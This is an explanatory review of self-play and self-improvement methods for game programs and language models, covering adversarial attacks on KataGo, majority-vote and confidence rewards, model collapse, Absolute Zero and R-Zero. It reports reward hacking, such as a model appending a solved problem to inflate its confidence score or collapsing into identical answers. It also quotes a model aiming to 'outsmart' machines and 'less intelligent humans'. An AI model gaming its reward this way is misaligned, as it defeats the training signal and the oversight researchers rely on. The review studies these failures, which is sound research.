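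Training against a mixture of past versions can prevent the cycle, because no single choice beats all three of rock, paper and scissors. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that idealized forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, while ordinary self-play may not. AlphaGo Zero trained on its latest 500,000 games, which covered about 20 rounds of play, and Silver and colleagues saw no oscillation. Its growing strength against outside opponents is better evidence of progress than its wins against itself.

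DeepMind expected self-play to have more trouble in StarCraft II, a video game about building and commanding armies, because many strategies have a specific counter. Its AlphaStar program (2019) therefore trained in a league, where the main agents played each other and frozen copies of past agents, facing the opponents they found hardest more often. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses. An exploiter could rely on one trick that would fail against most players, but once a copy of it joined the league, the main agents had to learn a defence. AlphaStar, which had first learned from human games, ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

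The idea is still in use. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains against a pool of its best earlier versions. The program also uses the history of previous hands to exploit weak opponents, because an equilibrium strategy protects a player from losing but doesn't win as much as possible from someone who plays badly. A league takes more computation than ordinary self-play, and it can only correct an agent's weaknesses if some opponent in the league has found them.

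### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo, a free Go program that learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, had no such exploiters. Wang and colleagues built one, known as an adversary. It started from random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first weaker versions and then stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves. During its search, it queried KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

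The first adversary won by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under Tromp-Taylor rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the patched version of KataGo, found a deeper problem. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. An unpatched KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games with 4,096 visits per move, a level of search that makes it far stronger than any human. It still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million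 visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer as players of games like Go get stronger.

People can also learn the ring attack. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have used the attack against several more leading programs.

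### Attempts to defend it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. Soon afterwards, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a newer network that used only 32 visits per move. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the first of these two, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the second, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Newly trained adversaries beat all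 three defences.

| Defence | Successful attack | Adversary's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | Ring | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Modified ring | 47% | 4,096 |
| More such training, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Positions from newer attacks added, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 42% | 65,536 |
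| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with many stones open to capture | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Modified ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Defending against a known attack took little computation, and most of the computation in the nine-round procedure went into finding new attacks. The networks did not generalize well from one ring to another, although humans find the rings much alike and about equally easy to defend against.

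Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. A program that plays only against an equal with the same habits may stop exploring. KataGo's developer gives a more specific explanation in a comment on *Beyond the board*, a post about these experiments. Ordinary fights come up often in self-play, but ring-shaped groups are rare, and they differ in size, internal shape and surroundings. The network trains on too few of them to learn a general method. In support of this, a comment on *Go has been un-solved* reports that the network's predictions changed dramatically within two months once a few tenths of a percent of games started with rings on the board.

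The "gift" attack has a similar explanation. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This rule rarely affects the result of a game, and changing it doesn't change the network's predictions in these positions.

Networks trained on human games have the same gap. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. In a test based on 24 of the original adversary's games, the attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91% against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. So self-play is probably not the only cause, and rare positions are a problem whether the training games come from humans or self-play. The mixed network is promising,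 but Ju and colleagues tested it on an existing attack, and several of KataGo's defences passed that kind of test before a new adversary beat them.

In Schaul's terms, this is a failure of coverage, because the score in Go is always correct. Playing more games doesn't necessarily fix it. Volunteers have contributed more than 93 million training games to the current run, according to KataGo's website. The site also rates new networks against various others to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but these are all KataGo networks, so they may share the same blind spots.

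The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Shin won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding fights. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, so KataGo's lead in normal play may be smaller than they believed, though it is still ahead. Shin had said beforehand that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

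A month later Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing chaotically, like someone who doesn't know the game, even after giving the program nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) includes no match results, so it is weak evidence about current networks, though Ke's claim fits what Wang and colleagues found.

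### Beyond two-player zero-sum games

Go, chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Noam Brown, who helped create the poker program Libratus, has argued that self-play is particularly suited to two-player zero-sum games. In these games, an equilibrium strategy does at least as well on average against any opponent as it would against a perfect one. A program that reached equilibrium by playing itself would therefore have this guarantee even against humans it had never played. KataGo has not reached equilibrium, but moving closer to it would make the program harder to beat.

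When players need to cooperate, a program that does well with a copy of itself may still do badly with other partners. For example, two copies of a driving program that practise together might both learn to keep to the left. They would avoid colliding with each other but would endanger other drivers in France, where people drive on the right.

Most uses of language involve some cooperation, so the guarantee that applies to self-play in zero-sum games does not cover them. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had language models negotiate with copies of themselves and repeatedly fine-tuned them on the more successful conversations. The researchers could change the game's reward to make it cooperative, competitive or something in between. Self-play improved the models' performance even without the guarantee.

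Researchers can also keep the zero-sum game and look for improvements in other skills. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on games such as tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker. Training on Kuhn poker alone improved mathematical reasoning by 8.7% and general reasoning by 8.4%, according to the paper's summary, and self-play did better than fine-tuning on 25,000 expert games. The models had an exact score and a well-matched opponent, but the score measured only whether they won the game. The improvement in mathematics was a side effect, and the reward would not have corrected the training if it had made the models worse at mathematics.

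## Choosing what scores the attempts

Most self-improvement loops use a score closer to their goal than SPIRAL's game results were to mathematics. The score's reliability largely determines how long training can run before it goes wrong. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank the options from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's assessment of its own work, and observe that demonstrated improvements follow the same order.

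### Proof checkers and tests

A proof checker such as Lean's kernel is the most reliable source of a score, but it can't check whether a formal statement means what a person intended or whether it was worth proving. For example, someone might want a proof that all numbers with a certain property are even, but accidentally define the property so that no number has it. The statement is then true only because there are no such numbers, and a one-line proof earns the full reward. A model that chooses its own statements could also collect rewards by proving easy ones.

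Running a program can check a wider range of work. For example, a simulator can test whether a design works. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LADDER, a system that learns to solve integrals. Finding the right formula is hard, but a program can check a proposed formula with little computation by evaluating it at sample points.

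Tests cover only some cases, so a model could pass a fixed set by storing the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. Hidden tests and fresh random inputs make this harder. Most test suites also ignore qualities such as readability. He and colleagues argue that outside checks stay equally reliable as the model improves, because a compiler works the same way whoever wrote the code. That is true of Lean's kernel but less true of a test suite, since a stronger model may find gaps that a weaker one never reached. Evolutionary program search has the same problem when its evaluator contains an error.

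### Learned judges

A learned judge can score essays, research plans and informal proofs, which a program can't check. But it learns its standards from examples, so it may reward features that often accompany good work rather than quality itself. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine judges on 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer in 54% of cases, barely better than chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in only 28% of the formatting cases, usually choosing the answer with the more attractive layout instead.

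A rubric, an explicit list of criteria, helped all nine judges. GPT-5.1 rose to 75%, and the best judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 84%. The researchers picked these cases because they were misleading, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary comparisons. But reinforcement learning reinforces whatever scores well, so a model in training may start to produce misleading cases much more often.

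A judge can also become too weak to score a model well as that model improves. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paired different models as writers and judges. They found that stronger judges filtered answers better and that stronger writers' answers were harder to filter. When models rated their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common rating was 10.

### Why a model can learn from its own judgement

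Even a model that grades itself generously can gain from its own grades if they are higher for its better answers. This is most plausible where checking is easier than producing. Filling in a Sudoku grid may take a long search, for example, but checking a completed grid only means looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues measure the advantage with the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

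Here f is the model that writes the answers and g is the model that scores them. J is the true average quality, such as the share of correct answers, and û_g is the score from g. The function w turns that score into a weight, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, and f[w(û_g)] is the answers after this weighting. If 40% of a model's answers are correct but 55% of those it accepts are, the gap is 15 percentage points. If the model learns to imitate the accepted answers accurately, one round of training should raise its accuracy by about that much.

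The experiments used 128 answers per question from several families of open models. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B was right 41.45% of the time, and filtering its answers added only 0.28 points, since a model that can't produce a fact usually can't verify it either. On 4-by-4 Sudoku, the same model solved 8.8% of puzzles and filtering added 17 points. Smaller models gained nothing on Sudoku, apparently because they couldn't reliably follow even the simple procedure for checking a grid.

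The gap also limits how much a model can gain from repeated self-training. When Song and colleagues trained models on their own accepted answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Larger models started higher but levelled off about as quickly. Some models gained more than the gap in the first round, but only because they had learned to format their answers correctly.

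### Sharpening and the no-new-information argument

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe self-improvement as "sharpening", which means concentrating a model's probability on the responses it already rates highly. For a prompt x, a perfectly sharpened model would return

π̂(x) ≈ arg max over y of r_self(y | x; π_base)

where π_base is the original model, y is a possible response and r_self is the original model's own score for it. In the simplest version, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole response.

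A model can need training to produce its own most probable response because it writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and the most probable first token may not lead to the most probable response. If the best-scoring response has a probability of 1%, the best of 50 attempts will be that response 39% of the time. Training on the best-scoring attempts can then teach the model to produce such responses in one attempt. In tests with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often beat writing the most probable token at each step.

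One objection is that a closed loop shouldn't be able to learn anything new. It only processes what is already in the model, and by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about the outside world.

Huang and colleagues reply that the benefit is computational. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, but most people would need some work to find 89 and 97, while multiplying them to check the answer takes only a moment. In the same way, a model may contain what it needs to solve a problem without being able to produce the solution directly. AlphaGo Zero is an extreme example. It had the rules of Go from the start, and those rules determine which moves are best, so self-play made information it already had usable.

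The reply works well for mathematics and games but badly for facts, since calculation can't reveal something like a stranger's birthday. This fits the trivia result. Even where calculation helps, perfect sharpening will produce a wrong response every time if the model gives that response its highest score. Simple filtering also works only if the original model has a reasonable chance of producing good responses. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can get around that requirement, but it still optimizes for whatever the original model scores highest.

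### Majority voting

*TTRL* (Test-Time Reinforcement Learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used agreement between attempts as the reward. For each problem, the model writes 64 attempts. A program extracts the final answers and treats the most common one as correct. Attempts with that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. A GRPO update then uses 32 of the attempts. The researchers trained the model on the test questions, without the answers.

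Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem test. It fell slightly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 29.1% to 27.7%. A smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 17 on the hardest. Its votes improved as it did, so the accuracy of the first vote was not a limit. On another competition set, its average attempt ended more than 20 points above that accuracy.

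Zuo and colleagues partly explain why wrong votes did so little damage. At the start of training on AIME, the vote was correct for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most of them didn't match the wrong vote, and these attempts rightly got 0. But whenever the vote is wrong, every attempt that gets a 1 is wrong too, so the update still makes a wrong answer more likely.

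Some of the gain must therefore come from something other than learning the right answers. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which almost all the initial votes were wrong, and it still improved on two other tests. Shorter responses may be part of the explanation. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the smaller TTRL model's average response fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the model probably ran out of space less often. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls it an open question when training without labels works, and notes that some gains may come from test problems in the earlier training data or even from meaningless rewards.

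### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 40% of attempts, gives one particular wrong answer in 50%, and spreads the remaining 10% over other answers. In a vote among 64 attempts, that wrong answer will win about 80% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error: the model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a different answer. In this example the main problem is that the most common answer is wrong, and sampling error occasionally helps by letting the correct answer win.

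If the wrong answer gets 32 of the 64 votes, the mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation. In the group-relative update, each attempt with the wrong answer gets an advantage of +1, and each correct attempt gets −1. He and colleagues calculate where such training leads. If the winning answer has probability p, and training on that vote continues until it can gain no more, the new probability is

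p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, and the wrong answer winning each vote, the probabilities change as follows:

| Round | Common wrong answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. Four attempts would include a correct one 87% of the time before training, but only 14% of the time after three rounds. A verifier would have rewarded the correct attempts instead, and the first round would have raised their share from 40% to 64%.

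The winning answer's probability approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning and each update makes it more likely, as proved by He and colleagues. This helps when the most common answer is correct. If a model's most common answer is right on 70% of problems, but only half of its attempts are right overall, making that answer more likely on each problem separately could raise the model's accuracy to 70%. To exceed 70%, the most common answer would have to change from wrong to right on some problems.

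Rewarding a model for confidence seems rarely to change whether it answers the training problem correctly. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model this way on 25 problems, one at a time. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it had started with.

### Confidence and self-grading

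Voting needs answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoided this requirement by rewarding the model's confidence in its own text. Their method, Intuitor, uses a measure called self-certainty:

self-certainty = average over the response of KL(U ‖ p)

At each token, p is the model's probability for every possible next token, and U gives them all the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much p and U differ. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a score of 0, and 90% and 10% give 0.51. Intuitor uses these scores in GRPO in place of correctness.

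Intuitor, which rewards a model's confidence in its own responses, raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2% after training on 7,500 mathematics problems. GRPO, which used the correct answers for its reward, reached 63.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence reward encourages clearer reasoning because it applies to the whole response.

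The scorer has to change along with the model. When the researchers used a frozen copy of the original model to measure confidence, the trained model learned to add an already solved problem to the end of its answer. The extra text was easy to predict, so it raised the score. Around step 100, responses suddenly became longer and accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer during training prevented this in their runs.

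A model can also grade its answers in words. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt and grade them out of five. They then trained it to prefer its highest-rated answer to its lowest-rated one, and repeated the process with the new model. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following judged by another language model. The answers also became much longer, so some of the improvement may reflect a preference for length.

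### Gains followed by collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran majority-vote training for longer and on larger collections of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly doubled its average score on three held-out competition tests. For the first few hundred steps, it improved about as fast as a copy trained on the correct answers. On the 17,398 problems of the DAPO collection, however, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the copy trained on correct answers kept improving. Its peak was about 75% of the other copy's final performance.

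The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model was responding to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. All its attempts agreed, so they earned full reward. This error is more damaging than the one in the 40–50 example because the answer no longer depends on the problem.

He et al. tried to prevent the collapse by adjusting the training settings. They tested majority voting and four confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. How it failed depended on the reward. One confidence reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, which favours short text, and the model's answers became too brief. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the response, and the model padded its answers with repetition. The model declined more slowly with majority voting and with the fourth confidence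 reward, self-certainty.

Stability also depends on the starting model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested both of these slower methods and found that only one model, already specialized in mathematics, stayed stable with majority voting. Even that model collapsed with self-certainty, so Intuitor's stability with an up-to-date scorer may not last in longer runs.

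| Study | Model and problems | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 17,398 problems | Majority vote | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, about 17,000 problems | Majority vote, most stable settings | Collapse at about 1,000 steps |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, about 17,000 problems | Majority vote | Collapse by step 40 |
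| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 32 or 128 problems | Majority vote | Stable for all 600 steps |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | Self-certainty | Collapse after about 200 steps |

The stable run with few problems helps to explain TTRL's success on AIME 2024, which has only 30. With so few, the model's answers to each problem soon all match, so the rewards become equal and the updates stop. With thousands of problems, more agreement on some of them would always raise the reward, and giving the same answer to every problem eventually becomes the easiest way to raise it.

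Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. Stopping training at the right time worked well, and correct answers to 1% of the problems were enough to identify the peak. Training on the easiest third of the problems also prevented a collapse during three passes through them. A third method was to take the votes once from the original model and keep them fixed. A frozen scorer helped here but failed for Intuitor. Fixed votes reward only a particular answer to each problem, so the model can't succeed by always answering 1, but almost any predictable text can score well on a frozen measure of confidence.

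The time a model takes to collapse under majority voting can help predict how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. In a study of seven models by He and colleagues, those that lasted longer before collapsing gained more from ordinary training. The test needed no correct answers and used less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven models in the ordinary way.

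He et al. expect outside checks to avoid the ceiling. Their main experiment on this used Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The model judged whether its own solutions were correct. At about step 200 it began to exploit its own judgement, but the judgements then recovered and its true accuracy kept rising. They class this as an external reward because checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the solution. But the model was still the judge, so the result is better evidence for self-grading on easily checked tasks than for outside verifiers.

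### Training on unfiltered output

The simplest loop has no score and trains each new model on whatever the last one wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it generate a replacement for that text. They trained the next model on the replacement and repeated the process. In what they called model collapse, the output became worse over the generations, and rare content disappeared first.

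Variety can disappear over repeated rounds of sampling and fitting. If you draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, and draw the next 100 from the new curve, the expected variance falls by 1% each round because small samples tend to understate the spread. After 100 rounds, it is 37% of the original.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reply that the damage comes from discarding earlier data. They kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple linear model, the error grows steadily with the number of rounds if new data replaces old, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its initial value if the data accumulates. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its errors matter less. Experiments with language models and image generators showed a similar difference.

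Keeping the old data stops a model from getting much worse, but there is no reason to expect improvement unless the loop also selects its better outputs. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that filtering generated data with even an imperfect verifier could prevent collapse on a mathematical task and in news summarization. Shafayat and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far such findings apply to reinforcement learning, which doesn't simply imitate the generated text.

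Filtering also has limits. Yu and colleagues report that a model trained repeatedly on its own selected answers rose from 45.3% to 50.6% on mathematics tests by the third round, but further rounds brought little or no gain. Song and colleagues found that pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k during repeated self-training, so the models became more reliable on a single attempt while losing some of the correct answers they had previously found only rarely.

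## Having the model write its own problems

TTRL, Intuitor and similar methods let a model score its own answers, but people still wrote the problems. In proposer-solver training, the model writes the problems too, but somebody has to know the answers. The model could learn a lot from problems slightly too hard for it, but it will often get their solutions wrong.

### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by making every problem a puzzle about a short Python program. The model writes the program and a computer runs it, so the model doesn't need to know the answer.

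Suppose a program adds the two largest numbers in a list. Given the input [3, 1, 4], it returns 7. Such a program can provide three kinds of task:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it. Here [5, 2] is as good an answer as [3, 1, 4].
- In induction, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program.

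One model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. A training step works like this:

1. The proposer reads a few earlier problems from a store and writes a program and an input that differ from them. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program to get the output. The system rejects a program that crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs.
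3. The solver attempts the problem, and Python checks the answer. In induction, the solver's program must also work on inputs that the solver has not seen, so it can't simply list the examples.
4. Both roles receive rewards, and a single update changes the shared weights.

The store began with one program, which returned its input unchanged. The untrained model wrote the rest of the starting set.

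The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The proposer's reward depends on p, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer reward = 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1

The update resembles GRPO but compares each reward with others for the same role and task type rather than with those for other attempts at the same problem.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the programming average and the mathematics average.

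| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

Among the Coder models, larger ones gained more. The 7B Coder model scored 1.8 points higher overall than Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated mathematics problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. Starting from the same model, Absolute Zero scored 46.8 to Open-Reasoner-Zero's 48.6, so human problems gave the better result in the fairer comparison.

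Mathematics scores improved more than programming scores in every row, even though all training tasks were about code. Puzzles about Python are unlikely to teach much new mathematics, so the models probably became better at using what they already knew. Some programming scores fell. The ordinary 14B model dropped from 78.0 to 70.7 on HumanEval+, a test of writing short functions.

Training the proposer helped only slightly. When Zhao and colleagues trained just the solver of the ordinary 7B model, the overall score fell by 1.4 points. It fell by 3.5 points when they used deduction tasks alone, and by 3 when they hid the earlier problems from the proposer. Variety seems to have mattered more than training the proposer to aim at the right difficulty. Some attempts to force harder problems failed. When the model was told to build new programs out of old ones, it often wrote a program that simply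 called an old one and returned its result.

At step 132, Llama-3.1-8B was planning a new puzzle and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They report several worrying passages from this model and conclude that such systems still need human oversight. The sentence is somewhat less alarming in context, because the model had been told to write a puzzle that could serve as an IQ test for a "test subject", which is close to asking it to outsmart the solver. But there was nothing in the instructions about less intelligent humans, and when a model writes its own training material, training can reinforce such text before anyone reads it.

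### R-Zero and the right level of difficulty

Most questions can't be turned into a program that computes the answer. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore had a model write mathematics problems in words and treated the solver's most common answer as correct.

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. The proposer learns to write problems that the solver answers inconsistently, while the solver stays fixed. The proposer then writes 8,000 problems, and the solver attempts each one ten times. A problem enters the training set only if the solver's most common answer appears three to seven times. The solver trains on these problems with the majority-vote reward, and then the next round begins.

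The proposer's reward is

proposer reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for writing problems that closely resemble others in the same batch. To compare this formula with Absolute Zero's, suppose for now that p is the solve rate in both:

| Solve rate p | Absolute Zero: 1 − p, zero at both ends | R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
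| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's formula favours the hardest problems that the solver can still sometimes solve. R-Zero's formula favours problems that the solver gets right half the time, where the group-relative update is also strongest. R-Zero justifies this choice with a theoretical lower bound on how much the solver could still learn from a problem. The bound is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate on the problem. This product is 0.25 at p = 1/2 and about 0.11 at p = 1/8.

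The two formulas differ less in practice than they do in the table, because the system has to estimate p, the solver's true chance of success, from a few attempts. The solver will usually fail every attempt at a very hard problem, and the proposer then gets no reward. With eight attempts, the expected reward under Absolute Zero's formula is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is highest when p is about 26%, so a proposer that maximizes its average reward would write problems that the solver gets right about one time in four.

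The larger difference is that p in Absolute Zero is the share of attempts verified as correct by running Python, while in R-Zero it is the share that agree with the most common answer, which may be wrong. A badly worded question can therefore receive the maximum reward. If the proposer asks how many months have 28 days, half the answers might be 1 and the other half 12. The reward would then be 1, even though the answers differ only because the question is ambiguous.

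Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1. A fourth round lowered it to 46.5, and many longer runs show a similar decline. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on the same tests, R-Zero scored 3.5 points higher than Absolute Zero with the 4B model and 1 point higher with an 8B model. The comparison somewhat favours R-Zero, which was trained on mathematics, while Absolute Zero was trained on code.

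Training the proposer helped more here than in Absolute Zero. With an untrained proposer, the 4B model scored 4.9 points lower. Removing the agreement filter lowered its score by 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 in general reasoning, possibly because this let in more questions that were unclear or had unreliable answers.

### Labels that get worse as problems get harder

Huang and colleagues checked the solver's majority answers against those of two stronger models. GPT-4o graded 200 problems from each of the first three rounds, and Gemini graded a separate sample of 500.

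| Round | Labels correct, according to GPT-4o | Labels correct, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | Not reported | 42.2% |

Both graders can make mistakes, and they differ by 14 points in the third round, but both show a steep decline. The problems had also become harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the solver from the first round got 59% of that round's problems right and 47% of the third round's.

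The proposer's reward helps explain the decline, because it steers the proposer towards problems on which the vote is least reliable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* analyzes the simplest case, in which there are only two possible answers. If the solver is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among nine attempts gives the correct answer 98% of the time. This drops to 62% if the solver is right 55% of the time, and to 38% if it is right 45% of the time. When the solver is right less than half the time, taking more votes makes the label worse, because the wrong answer is the more common one.

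Varied wrong answers also protect R-Zero less than they protected TTRL. R-Zero's filter keeps a problem only if at least three in ten answers agree, so when the vote is wrong, at least 30% of the answers are the same wrong answer.

Even so, bad labels don't fully explain when a model stops improving. The 4B model scored best after the third round, when Gemini judged fewer than half its labels correct. A 0.6B model peaked after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were judged correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-written material may also reduce variety or amplify a model's biases.

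Using separate models for the two roles improved the labels. When one model played both, Gemini judged 63.4% of labels correct in the first round and 32.6% in the third. The researchers suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it gets its labels by running Python code, so overconfidence can't affect them.

A newer variant rewards disagreement between solvers as well as within one. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) gives each problem to several versions of the solver, finds the most common answer from each, and gives the proposer a larger reward if these answers differ. A problem on which every version alternates between the same two answers would then get a smaller reward than one that different versions answer differently. But the versions may share a mistake, and disagreement still can't show which answer is right.

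### What the data gate does

Absolute Zero uses a data gate, a filter that admits a self-written problem to training only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether this gate or the reward does more to keep training stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs it had written itself, in runs of up to 700 steps. When they turned the gate off, the system accepted any response it could parse.

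They also varied the rewards. The solver's grounded reward depends on how each answer compares with the program's real output, while its intrinsic reward depends on how many of the 16 attempts agree with the answer. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails. Failure is measured against the real output in the grounded version and against the proposer's own prediction of the output in the intrinsic version.

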